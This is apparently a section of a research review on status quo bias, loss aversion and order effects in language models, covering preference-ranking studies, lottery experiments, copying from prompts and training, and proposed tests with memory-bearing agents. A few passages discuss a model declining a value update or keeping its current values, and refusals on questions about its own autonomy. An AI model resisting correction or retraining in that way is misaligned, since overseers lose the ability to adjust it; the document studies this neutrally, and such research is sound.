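Models can give very unreliable answers to individual questions about themselves and still produce a stable ranking. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. The 32 qualities, which included honesty, pride and self-understanding, made 496 pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders and in eight versions of the question, giving 31,744 answers in all.

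On average, honesty won 84% of its comparisons in the basic version, the most of any quality, while pride came last with 10%. In the other versions, improving one quality would reduce the other, the update would go to another assistant, or the developers would make the choice. For each model, Yazan compared each quality's score before and after each change. Only 26 of the 384 differences were statistically significant, and 16 of those came from giving the update to another assistant. Claude Sonnet 5's score for pride, for example, rose from 18% to 37%.

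Yet many individual answers reversed when the options swapped places:

| Model | Pairs whose winner changed with the order |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.2% |

To see how both results can be true, suppose that a model has a fixed order of preference among the 32 qualities, but always takes the first option when two qualities are within eight places of each other. It will then reverse its answer for 220 of the 496 pairs, or 44%. Yazan counted such reversals as ties, worth half a win to each quality. The model's favourite quality beats 23 others outright and ties with eight, so its score is

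(23 + 8/2)/31 = 87%.

The second quality beats 22 others and ties with nine, so it scores 85%. Every quality further down also scores lower than the one above it, so the experimenter recovers the model's preference ranking exactly. The order in which the options are presented decides the close comparisons, but its effects cancel out in the scores.

The same calculation applies to defaults. If the model instead chose whichever of two closely ranked qualities was the default, and each was the default equally often, the ranking would again be perfect. A stable ranking is therefore not evidence that a default would have little effect on a particular pair. The ticket test uses one pair with equal expected values, which is probably the kind of close comparison where irrelevant features determine the choice.

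Some of the reversals may also be due to chance, since each model answered each version of a pair only once in each order. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 for position bias, where 1 means always choosing the same position. That is close to its reversal rate, which suggests that nearly all its reversals favoured the same position. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.07, well below its reversal rate, so more of its reversals were probably due to chance.

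The rankings may be less stable than the count of 26 significant differences suggests. Each score is based on only 31 comparisons, and the smallest significant change that Yazan describes was 11 percentage points, so the study could have missed many smaller ones. Counting reversals as ties also pulls scores towards 50%, making differences harder to detect in the two models that reversed most often. The results are good evidence that rewording the question didn't reorder the whole ranking, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on the scores of most qualities.

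A stable ranking also doesn't mean that a model will act on it. Honesty came first on average across these four models, but the 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The two studies mostly tested different models, and a model can want to become more honest and still avoid such questions. Still, a developer who saw only the ranking might expect the opposite behaviour.

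Lottery choices can be much steadier than this. Buchanan and Foster found that models' investment choices were almost perfectly transitive, meaning free of cycles, despite the bias towards the first option that they also found. Mikaelson and colleagues tested four recent models on a token gamble with dozens of changes in wording and format. Changing the order of the options moved Claude Opus 5's switching point by 0.95 tokens, and putting all the choices in one prompt moved it by 1.46. Order made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. (The text of the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its own figures show the opposite.)

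The researchers suspect that newer models are steadier because they calculate expected values and choose the option with the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. If so, the steadiness comes from the arithmetic and may disappear when the expected values are equal.

### Choices about the model's own future

Questions about a model's own situation have the same problems, and models often refuse to answer them. Tagliabue and Dung found that most commercial models they tried declined a questionnaire about their wellbeing up to 80–100% of the time, so the researchers studied only models that would answer. Those models generally changed their answers when the researchers made irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word.

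Claude Opus 5.5 refused every gamble for tokens that would go to the model itself. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the refusals to a safety filter that provides no explanation, so the refusals are not good evidence of what the model prefers. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never refused the same prompts.

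Anthropic tests some of its models' preferences before release. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, Anthropic's reports on Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 describe which tasks the models choose and relate those choices to harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency, a list that does not include risk. Tagliabue and Dung note that Anthropic has also given Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations.

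With that tool, the conversation continues unless the model ends it. A model that rarely uses the tool may prefer to continue, or it may just be leaving the default in place. A developer could tell these explanations apart by also testing the reverse arrangement, in which an abusive conversation ends after each reply unless the model asks to continue. If the model let most conversations continue under the first arrangement and let most end under the second, the default would explain its choices better than its attitude to abuse would.

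A model's stated wish to keep its current values is just as ambiguous. Yazan's prompts don't address this, because they say an update will happen and ask only what it should improve. A developer could write one prompt in which the update goes ahead unless the model objects, and another in which it goes ahead only if the model agrees. A model that accepted the update under the first prompt and declined it under the second would be following the default.

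A model that kept its values in both versions might endorse them, or it might favour them because it already has them. An experimenter can't give the model different values as easily as a different lottery ticket, but she could describe another assistant that already has the alternative values and ask whether its developers should replace them with the model's own. If the model would leave that assistant unchanged too, its answer about itself may reflect status quo bias.

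## Where the comparison between people and language models fails

Kőszegi and Rabin wrote their theory for people, who own things, remember what they expected and care how a gamble turns out. A language model answering the ticket test usually does none of these things. Some of these differences undermine the theory's predictions, and others are separate reasons the model might keep its default. Training may also have taught the model to answer as people do without weighing losses as they do. The theory could still describe the model's choices, but only if the model's loss aversion in one task predicts its choices in another.

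### No ticket and no prize

People at St Andrews received whatever their lottery paid, but a model that keeps ticket M neither gains nor loses anything from the outcome. If defaults work through gains and losses that the chooser will actually feel, telling a model that it owns M should not change its answer.

But the 1988 students owned no shares either, and making the riskier investment the default still moved their choices by 16 percentage points. The rise at St Andrews, from 45% to 61% among people who saw the same three lotteries, was the same size. So people may not need a real prize to show the effect. They know what it is like to own something and lose it, which probably helps them imagine the choice. A model has only text about losing things, but that large amount of text might be enough to produce similar answers.

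Because a model has no use for money, an economist also can't run a standard check on hypothetical answers, which is to pay half the participants and see whether they choose differently. She can instead vary how the prompt describes ownership, from "You own ticket M" to "Suppose you own ticket M" to "Someone owns ticket M. Which ticket would they prefer?" If the default affected the choice equally in all three versions, the model would probably be predicting what an owner would do.

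"You own ticket M" is also untrue. Economists don't allow deception in experiments, because people who stop trusting the experimenter may change their behaviour. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) doubts that the rule matters as much for models, which sample their answers from learned probabilities. That may be right about trust, since a model without memory can't carry distrust from one experiment to the next. But the wording still matters, because a model may answer differently if it treats the ticket as fiction rather than fact.

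### Expectations without memory

The Kőszegi-Rabin theory predicts that a default affects a choice more when the chooser has long expected to keep it. This prediction does not apply to a model without memory, which cannot have expectations about the tickets before it reads the prompt.

An experimenter can write the history into the prompt, for example by stating that the model received ticket M a week ago and had a 90% chance of keeping it. That sentence can affect the model's answer as much as any other. But the model reads about the week at the same time as the offer to swap, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin assume that new beliefs take time to become the reference point.

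A long, unrelated conversation between assigning the ticket and offering the swap might be a better substitute for time. If an expectation forms during the delay, the default's effect should grow with the length of the conversation, but if the default works only because the model has just read the letter M, the effect should shrink. That second result would count against the theory, or at least against the idea that more text can stand in for more time.

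### Defaults set by someone with authority

Developers train models to do what the person writing the prompt wants. If that person fills in a number or names a ticket, a model that keeps it may be interpreting the request correctly.

A model that weighs gains and losses equally could still follow every default out of deference, which undermines the prediction that a default has no effect when λ = 1. A strong tendency to choose the default therefore doesn't show that λ is above 1, and it may not even be a bias.

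People also defer to defaults, but the participants at St Andrews had their own money at stake, which gave them a reason to resist a bad suggestion. A model choosing between two imaginary tickets has no reason to resist even a slight hint.

If the prompt says that a coin toss decided the default, the default no longer implies advice from the organiser in the story. It could still imply advice from the person who wrote the prompt, who chose to mention that M was the default, and people usually mention things because they matter. The writer could add, "I have no view about which ticket you should choose." If the default still shifted the model's choices after both statements, deference would be a much less likely explanation. If the effect disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because small changes in wording can weaken a default's effect for no obvious reason.

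### Shares of people and repeated answers

At St Andrews, 61% of the people with a risky default kept it, and each of them chose once. That figure could come from a group in which 61% of people firmly prefer the risky lottery and 39% firmly prefer the safer one. When one model picks the risky lottery in 61% of 400 trials, the same percentage shows that the model leans slightly towards that lottery.

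Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes three ways to think of a model in an experiment: as one typical person, as a whole population, or as a collection of characters that a prompt can bring out. The second view would justify comparing a model's percentages directly with people's. But Liang cites work by Mei and colleagues, who found that a model's answers vary much less than people's. Human answers also tend to form several clusters, which suggests distinct types of people, while a model's usually form one.

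The difference matters most when a preference flips. For a group's support for the risky lottery to rise from 45% to 61%, at least 16 in every 100 people must choose differently. A model at a temperature near zero can go from choosing the lottery 0% of the time to 100% of the time because of a tiny change in its scores for the options. A group can also contain people who respond to a default in opposite ways, as Goette and colleagues found with loss-averse and gain-loving people. Repeated answers to one prompt can't show such a split if they all come from the same set of scores.

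Repeated answers can also make a result look more certain than it is. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices from six models, but those choices covered only four topics, such as a disease outbreak and a wildfire. They point out that their confidence intervals mainly reflect variation between runs of the same prompts, not uncertainty about new scenarios. Suppose that an effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average over four scenarios then has a standard error of

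20/√4 = 10 points,

however many times the researchers run each one.

Even with the same scenarios, people and models may do different tasks. Chandramouli and Gernand let both groups read cards with extra information before choosing. Their 198 students opened the cards one at a time and could stop whenever they liked. The models had to choose their cards before reading any, and nearly always took as many as they could. The students also saw the gain versions of the problems before the loss versions, and never saw the same topic described both ways.

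One person who answers many lottery questions would be a closer match for a model than a group of people who each answer one. Researchers could then compare the person and the model in log-odds, or treat each model as a single participant and test many models.

### Copying from the prompt

A model can also seem loss-averse because it is copying people who are. In *Mimicry without understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this by adding reports of human behaviour to the prompt. They then offered GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 gambles with an even chance of winning $6 or losing a stated amount.

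Some prompts contained the abstract of a real meta-analysis. Others described an invented experiment in which people had been either loss-averse or gain-seeking, with a sample of either 43 or 10,583 people. These are the average values of λ:

| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract of a study that put people's λ at 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract of a study that put it at 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
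| Invented loss-averse results, 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Invented loss-averse results, 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Invented gain-seeking results, 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Invented gain-seeking results, 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.09 with nothing added to the prompt. Adding the full text of the paper reporting strong loss aversion raised λ to 1.52, a smaller increase than adding the abstract alone produced.

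The rise from 1.09 to 1.79 may be mostly obedience. The prompts with abstracts told the model to answer using "only" the information provided, while the prompt with nothing added had no such instruction. A model that took this literally could use 1.96 as a rule and accept a gamble whenever $6 was more than 1.96 times the possible loss. It would accept a loss of $3 and refuse a loss of $4. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimate λ by averaging $6 divided by the largest loss accepted and $6 divided by the smallest loss refused, so this model would score

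(6/3 + 6/4)/2 = 1.75,

which is very close to GPT-4o's figure.

The invented experiments did not include that instruction, so they are better evidence of copying. Qwen seems to have repeated the majority's answers almost exactly, while GPT-4o copied much less. In the loss-averse version, at least half of the imaginary people accepted losses of $2 and $3, and most refused anything larger. A model that gave the same answers would have a λ of 1.75, and Qwen's was 1.74. In the gain-seeking version, most people accepted losses up to $6 and refused $7, which gives a λ of 0.93, almost the same as Qwen's.

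Sample size had little effect on either model's answers. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, because a result from 43 people could easily be chance. Their criticism is fair for GPT-4o, which already had a tendency of its own and should have moved further from it when the evidence was stronger. Sample size makes no difference to a model that repeats the majority's answer, because the percentages were the same.

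Two more of their experiments suggest how a default could have a similar effect. The models read about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows that they liked Tenits more. In another, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would, since 12 Tenits were worth more. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly in both cases, and GPT-4o always inferred that people liked Tenits more.

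A model might make the same mistake with "You own ticket M" and treat ownership as evidence that someone prefers M. It would then favour M even without an aversion to losing it. Nobody has tested this, but the ticket test could include a version in which the owner had no choice of ticket.

The models copied less when copying lowered the expected payout. In the first currency experiment, bias towards the popular currency affected 37.5% of choices when it cost nothing and 17% when it halved the expected payout. When GPT-4o considered all the gambles together, the invented results changed its answers only where the possible win and loss were equal. The two tickets also have equal expected values, so copying could strongly affect that choice but have almost no effect once the alternative pays a clear bonus.

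### Copying learned in training

All of this copying came from text in the prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that published studies of biases could become self-fulfilling when models learn from them, but they didn't train any models, so this is an inference.

It is easy to see how it could happen. Suppose that whenever people in the training text have one ticket and could swap it for another, they keep it 60% of the time. A model that gives keeping the ticket a probability of *p* has an average prediction error of

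−0.6 ln(*p*) − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards keeping the ticket 60% of the time. The people in the text may have kept their tickets because they disliked losses, but the model needs only to reproduce how often they did it. It could learn this habit without learning their caution about bets, or the other way round.

GPT-4o's λ is some evidence against a strong effect of this kind. The model's training data almost certainly included many reports that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. If these reports had influenced it as much as an abstract in the prompt did, its λ should have been close to 2 without the abstract, but it was 1.09. Later training in mathematics may have hidden the reports' influence, or text about loss aversion may have less influence when it isn't in the prompt.

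Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied which stage of training biases come from. They fine-tuned two small open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction set and, separately, on the other's, three times for each combination. They then tested the resulting models for 32 biases, including loss aversion and status quo bias. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions.

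But the groups were not very distinct. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, sorting the models by original training scored 0.10 and sorting them by instructions scored 0.03. Fine-tuning also had a larger effect than these scores suggest. On one test of whether a conclusion's plausibility distorts judgements of logic, neither model had a significant bias before fine-tuning, but afterwards OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Original training may set the direction of a bias that appears only after fine-tuning. The comparison covers the overall pattern of biases, so it doesn't show where status quo bias in particular comes from.

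### Raters who respond to wording

Another possible source is the human ratings that developers use in post-training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of these ratings don't express a settled preference. In one dataset, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

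They also compared people's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

Errors like these matter less if they cancel out across raters, as they did for two of the three pairs. The average ratings were 6.2 for both requests in one pair, and 48.2 and 49.3 in another. Only the reactor requests had clearly different averages, at 79.6 and 64.7. A model trained on average ratings would learn a large effect of wording from only that pair. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency biases the ratings, because the less consistent half of raters judged content to be 13 points less harmful on average. That is a good reason to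 worry about harm ratings, but it doesn't show that raters reward models for keeping defaults.

Their own survey adds little evidence. It had 15 participants and two pairs of reworded requests, and only one pair showed a significant difference (p = 0.025). They report that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by at least 15 points. This is hard to reconcile with an average shift of 17.7 points between the two wordings, which would normally require many more people to change their ratings by that much.

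A direct test would be to show raters two answers to the ticket question, one that keeps the default ticket and one that swaps it, and record which answer they prefer. If they preferred the answer that keeps the default even when the tickets were identical, their ratings could teach a model status quo bias.

### Famous problems in the training data

Researchers often test models with questions that may appear in the models' training data. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) takes or adapts many of its questions from well-known papers by Kahneman, Tversky and others. A model that gives the typical human answer to one of these questions may be repeating the published result.

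Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem and on newer scenarios. With no extra information, all six chose the safe option less often when the wording described losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4o mini chose it 83% of the time with gains and 23% with losses, although Marks and Vollberg had put its λ below 1. Either recall or diminishing sensitivity could cause this shift. Chandramouli and Gernand say they can't tell whether the models had seen their exact scenarios. The newer scenarios don't distinguish between these explanations, because they keep the disease problem's numbers, with 600 units at risk and a safe option that saves 200.

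Questionnaires provide better evidence of familiarity. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four published surveys of personality and values. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at identifying which trait each question measured. When asked to choose answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by an average of 0.1 points, while random answers would miss by about two.

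Some of this is probably understanding rather than memory, since anyone can guess that a question about being talkative measures extraversion. When prompted to reproduce the questions, the models produced versions that were on average no closer to the originals than a general description of the trait was. GPT-5 did better, filling in a missing keyword 79% of the time. These surveys don't include lotteries, but a model that can score a personality test may well be able to identify which answer counts as status quo bias.

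An experimenter can check for recall by comparing a model's answers to two prompts, one that only names a famous problem and one that describes it. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) does this with the trolley problem, and its longer prompt describes the trolley, the lever and the people on the tracks. The same test could work for the 1988 investment question, with a third prompt that changes the companies, returns and probabilities. If the default affected the answers to only the first two prompts, the model would probably be repeating a known result.

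To rule out recall altogether, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) recommends that researchers train their own model, use one whose training data is public, or study something that happened after a model's training data was collected. OLMo's data is public, so researchers could search it for the 1988 questions. They should also search for general discussions of status quo bias, because a model could apply the idea to tickets it has never seen.

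### Economic models as descriptions of choice

Reference-dependent theory may still be useful for a language model despite these differences. Economists can't observe a person's utility function either, so they infer it from choices, and a theory that predicts those choices well is useful even if nobody does the calculation in their head. Similarly, a language model that feels no loss could still choose as if losses counted for more than gains. If the theory predicted those choices well, it would be useful even though the ticket is imaginary and the habit came from copying.

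This is the strongest reply to the objections above, but it faces a demanding test, because the λ researchers measure in one task has to predict the size of the default effect in another. If they can choose a new λ for each task, the theory can fit almost any default effect without predicting any.

Suppose that a model gives up ticket M for K only when K pays a bonus of $500. If it compares the tickets ball by ball, with the same balls paying the higher prize on both, its λ must be

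(4,000 + 500)/(4,000 − 500) ≈ 1.29.

The model should then need a possible win of about $1,290 to accept an even chance of losing $1,000. If it accepts the gamble for a win of $1,050, loss aversion doesn't describe both choices.

People often fail this kind of test, as Chapman and colleagues found when they compared loss aversion with the endowment effect. In an earlier paper, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, the same researchers pooled published experiments on students. Even the price a student would pay for a lottery and the price they would accept to sell it had a correlation of only about 0.15 to 0.2. So a model that failed the test might still resemble people quite well, even though it would match the theory poorly.

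There is less reason to expect models to pass. Liang points out that a theory's logic ties its predictions together, but a language model's behaviour in one task need not constrain its behaviour in the next. The model might have learned a general representation of how people choose, which would make its answers more consistent, but researchers would have to show this.

Researchers could test whether λ correlates with default pull across many models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, they would need about 29 models, and for a correlation of 0.3, about 85. They would need more than this in practice, because models from the same developer aren't fully independent. Most current models also have similar values of λ, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

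It would be easier to change λ within one model. Adding an abstract about loss aversion raised GPT-4o's λ from 1.09 to 1.79. If the same λ governs its choice of tickets, the bonus required for it to give up M should rise from about $170 to about $1,130. However, the abstract could also affect the ticket choice directly, by bringing up people's reluctance to give up what they own. Invented results about gambles would reduce this risk because they don't mention ownership. They raised Qwen's λ from about 0.93 to 1.74. Under the same assumption, its required bonus should rise from zero to about $1,080. If Qwen was only repeating the majority's answers in those results, its choice of tickets shouldn't change, because the invented experiment had no tickets.

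Researchers could also ask how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains. Liang describes a measure called completeness:

(error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of a naive rule − lowest possible error).

The lowest possible error is that of the best rule using the same information. Suppose that assuming no default effect gives an average error of 20 percentage points, the theory gives 17, and the best possible rule gives 8. The theory then removes 3 of the 12 points that any rule could remove, so its completeness is 25%. The best rule still makes errors because the payoffs and the default alone can't predict changes that come from wording. A theory of wording might therefore explain more of a model's default effects than a better theory of losses would.

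### Agents with memory and resources

Long-running agents could have some of what is missing from a single prompt. For example, an agent might keep notes between sessions and receive computing time for a project under one of two plans. Plan K gives it 400 or 600 hours with equal probability, and plan M gives it nothing or 1,000 hours. If it has plan M and can swap it for K, its choice affects what it can do later, and it may have spent days expecting to keep M.

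Doing nothing would also become a real option. An agent that never opens the settings page keeps plan M without choosing it, so the experimenter could distinguish agents that decide to keep the default from those that never consider the choice.

With an agent, researchers could also run experiments that are impossible with people. They could make two copies of it and tell one that plan M is certain to stay in place and the other that there is a 50% chance of a forced swap, as Goette and colleagues did with objects. They could also delete the notes about plan M from one copy while leaving the plan in place. If that copy became more willing to swap, its willingness would depend more on the record of what it expected than on the plan it had.

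Real resources would bring new complications. An agent may keep plan M because it has organised its work around that plan, because switching takes effort, or because it thinks its owner chose the plan for a reason. The plans may also differ in usefulness even if their expected hours are equal. If the project needs at least 300 hours, plan M has a 50% chance of ruining it and plan K has none, so even an agent with no loss aversion should prefer K. If the project needs 800 hours, only M can provide enough. The experimenter would need a project in which every extra hour is worth about the same.

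With memory, researchers could also test whether default effects last, which Montero-Porras and colleagues couldn't do with a single round of the resource game. The effect might fade as it did in people, or an agent might read in its notes that it took 26 tokens last time and take 26 again. Researchers could check whether the notes alone cause this repetition by giving them to a new copy of the agent that had never seen the default.
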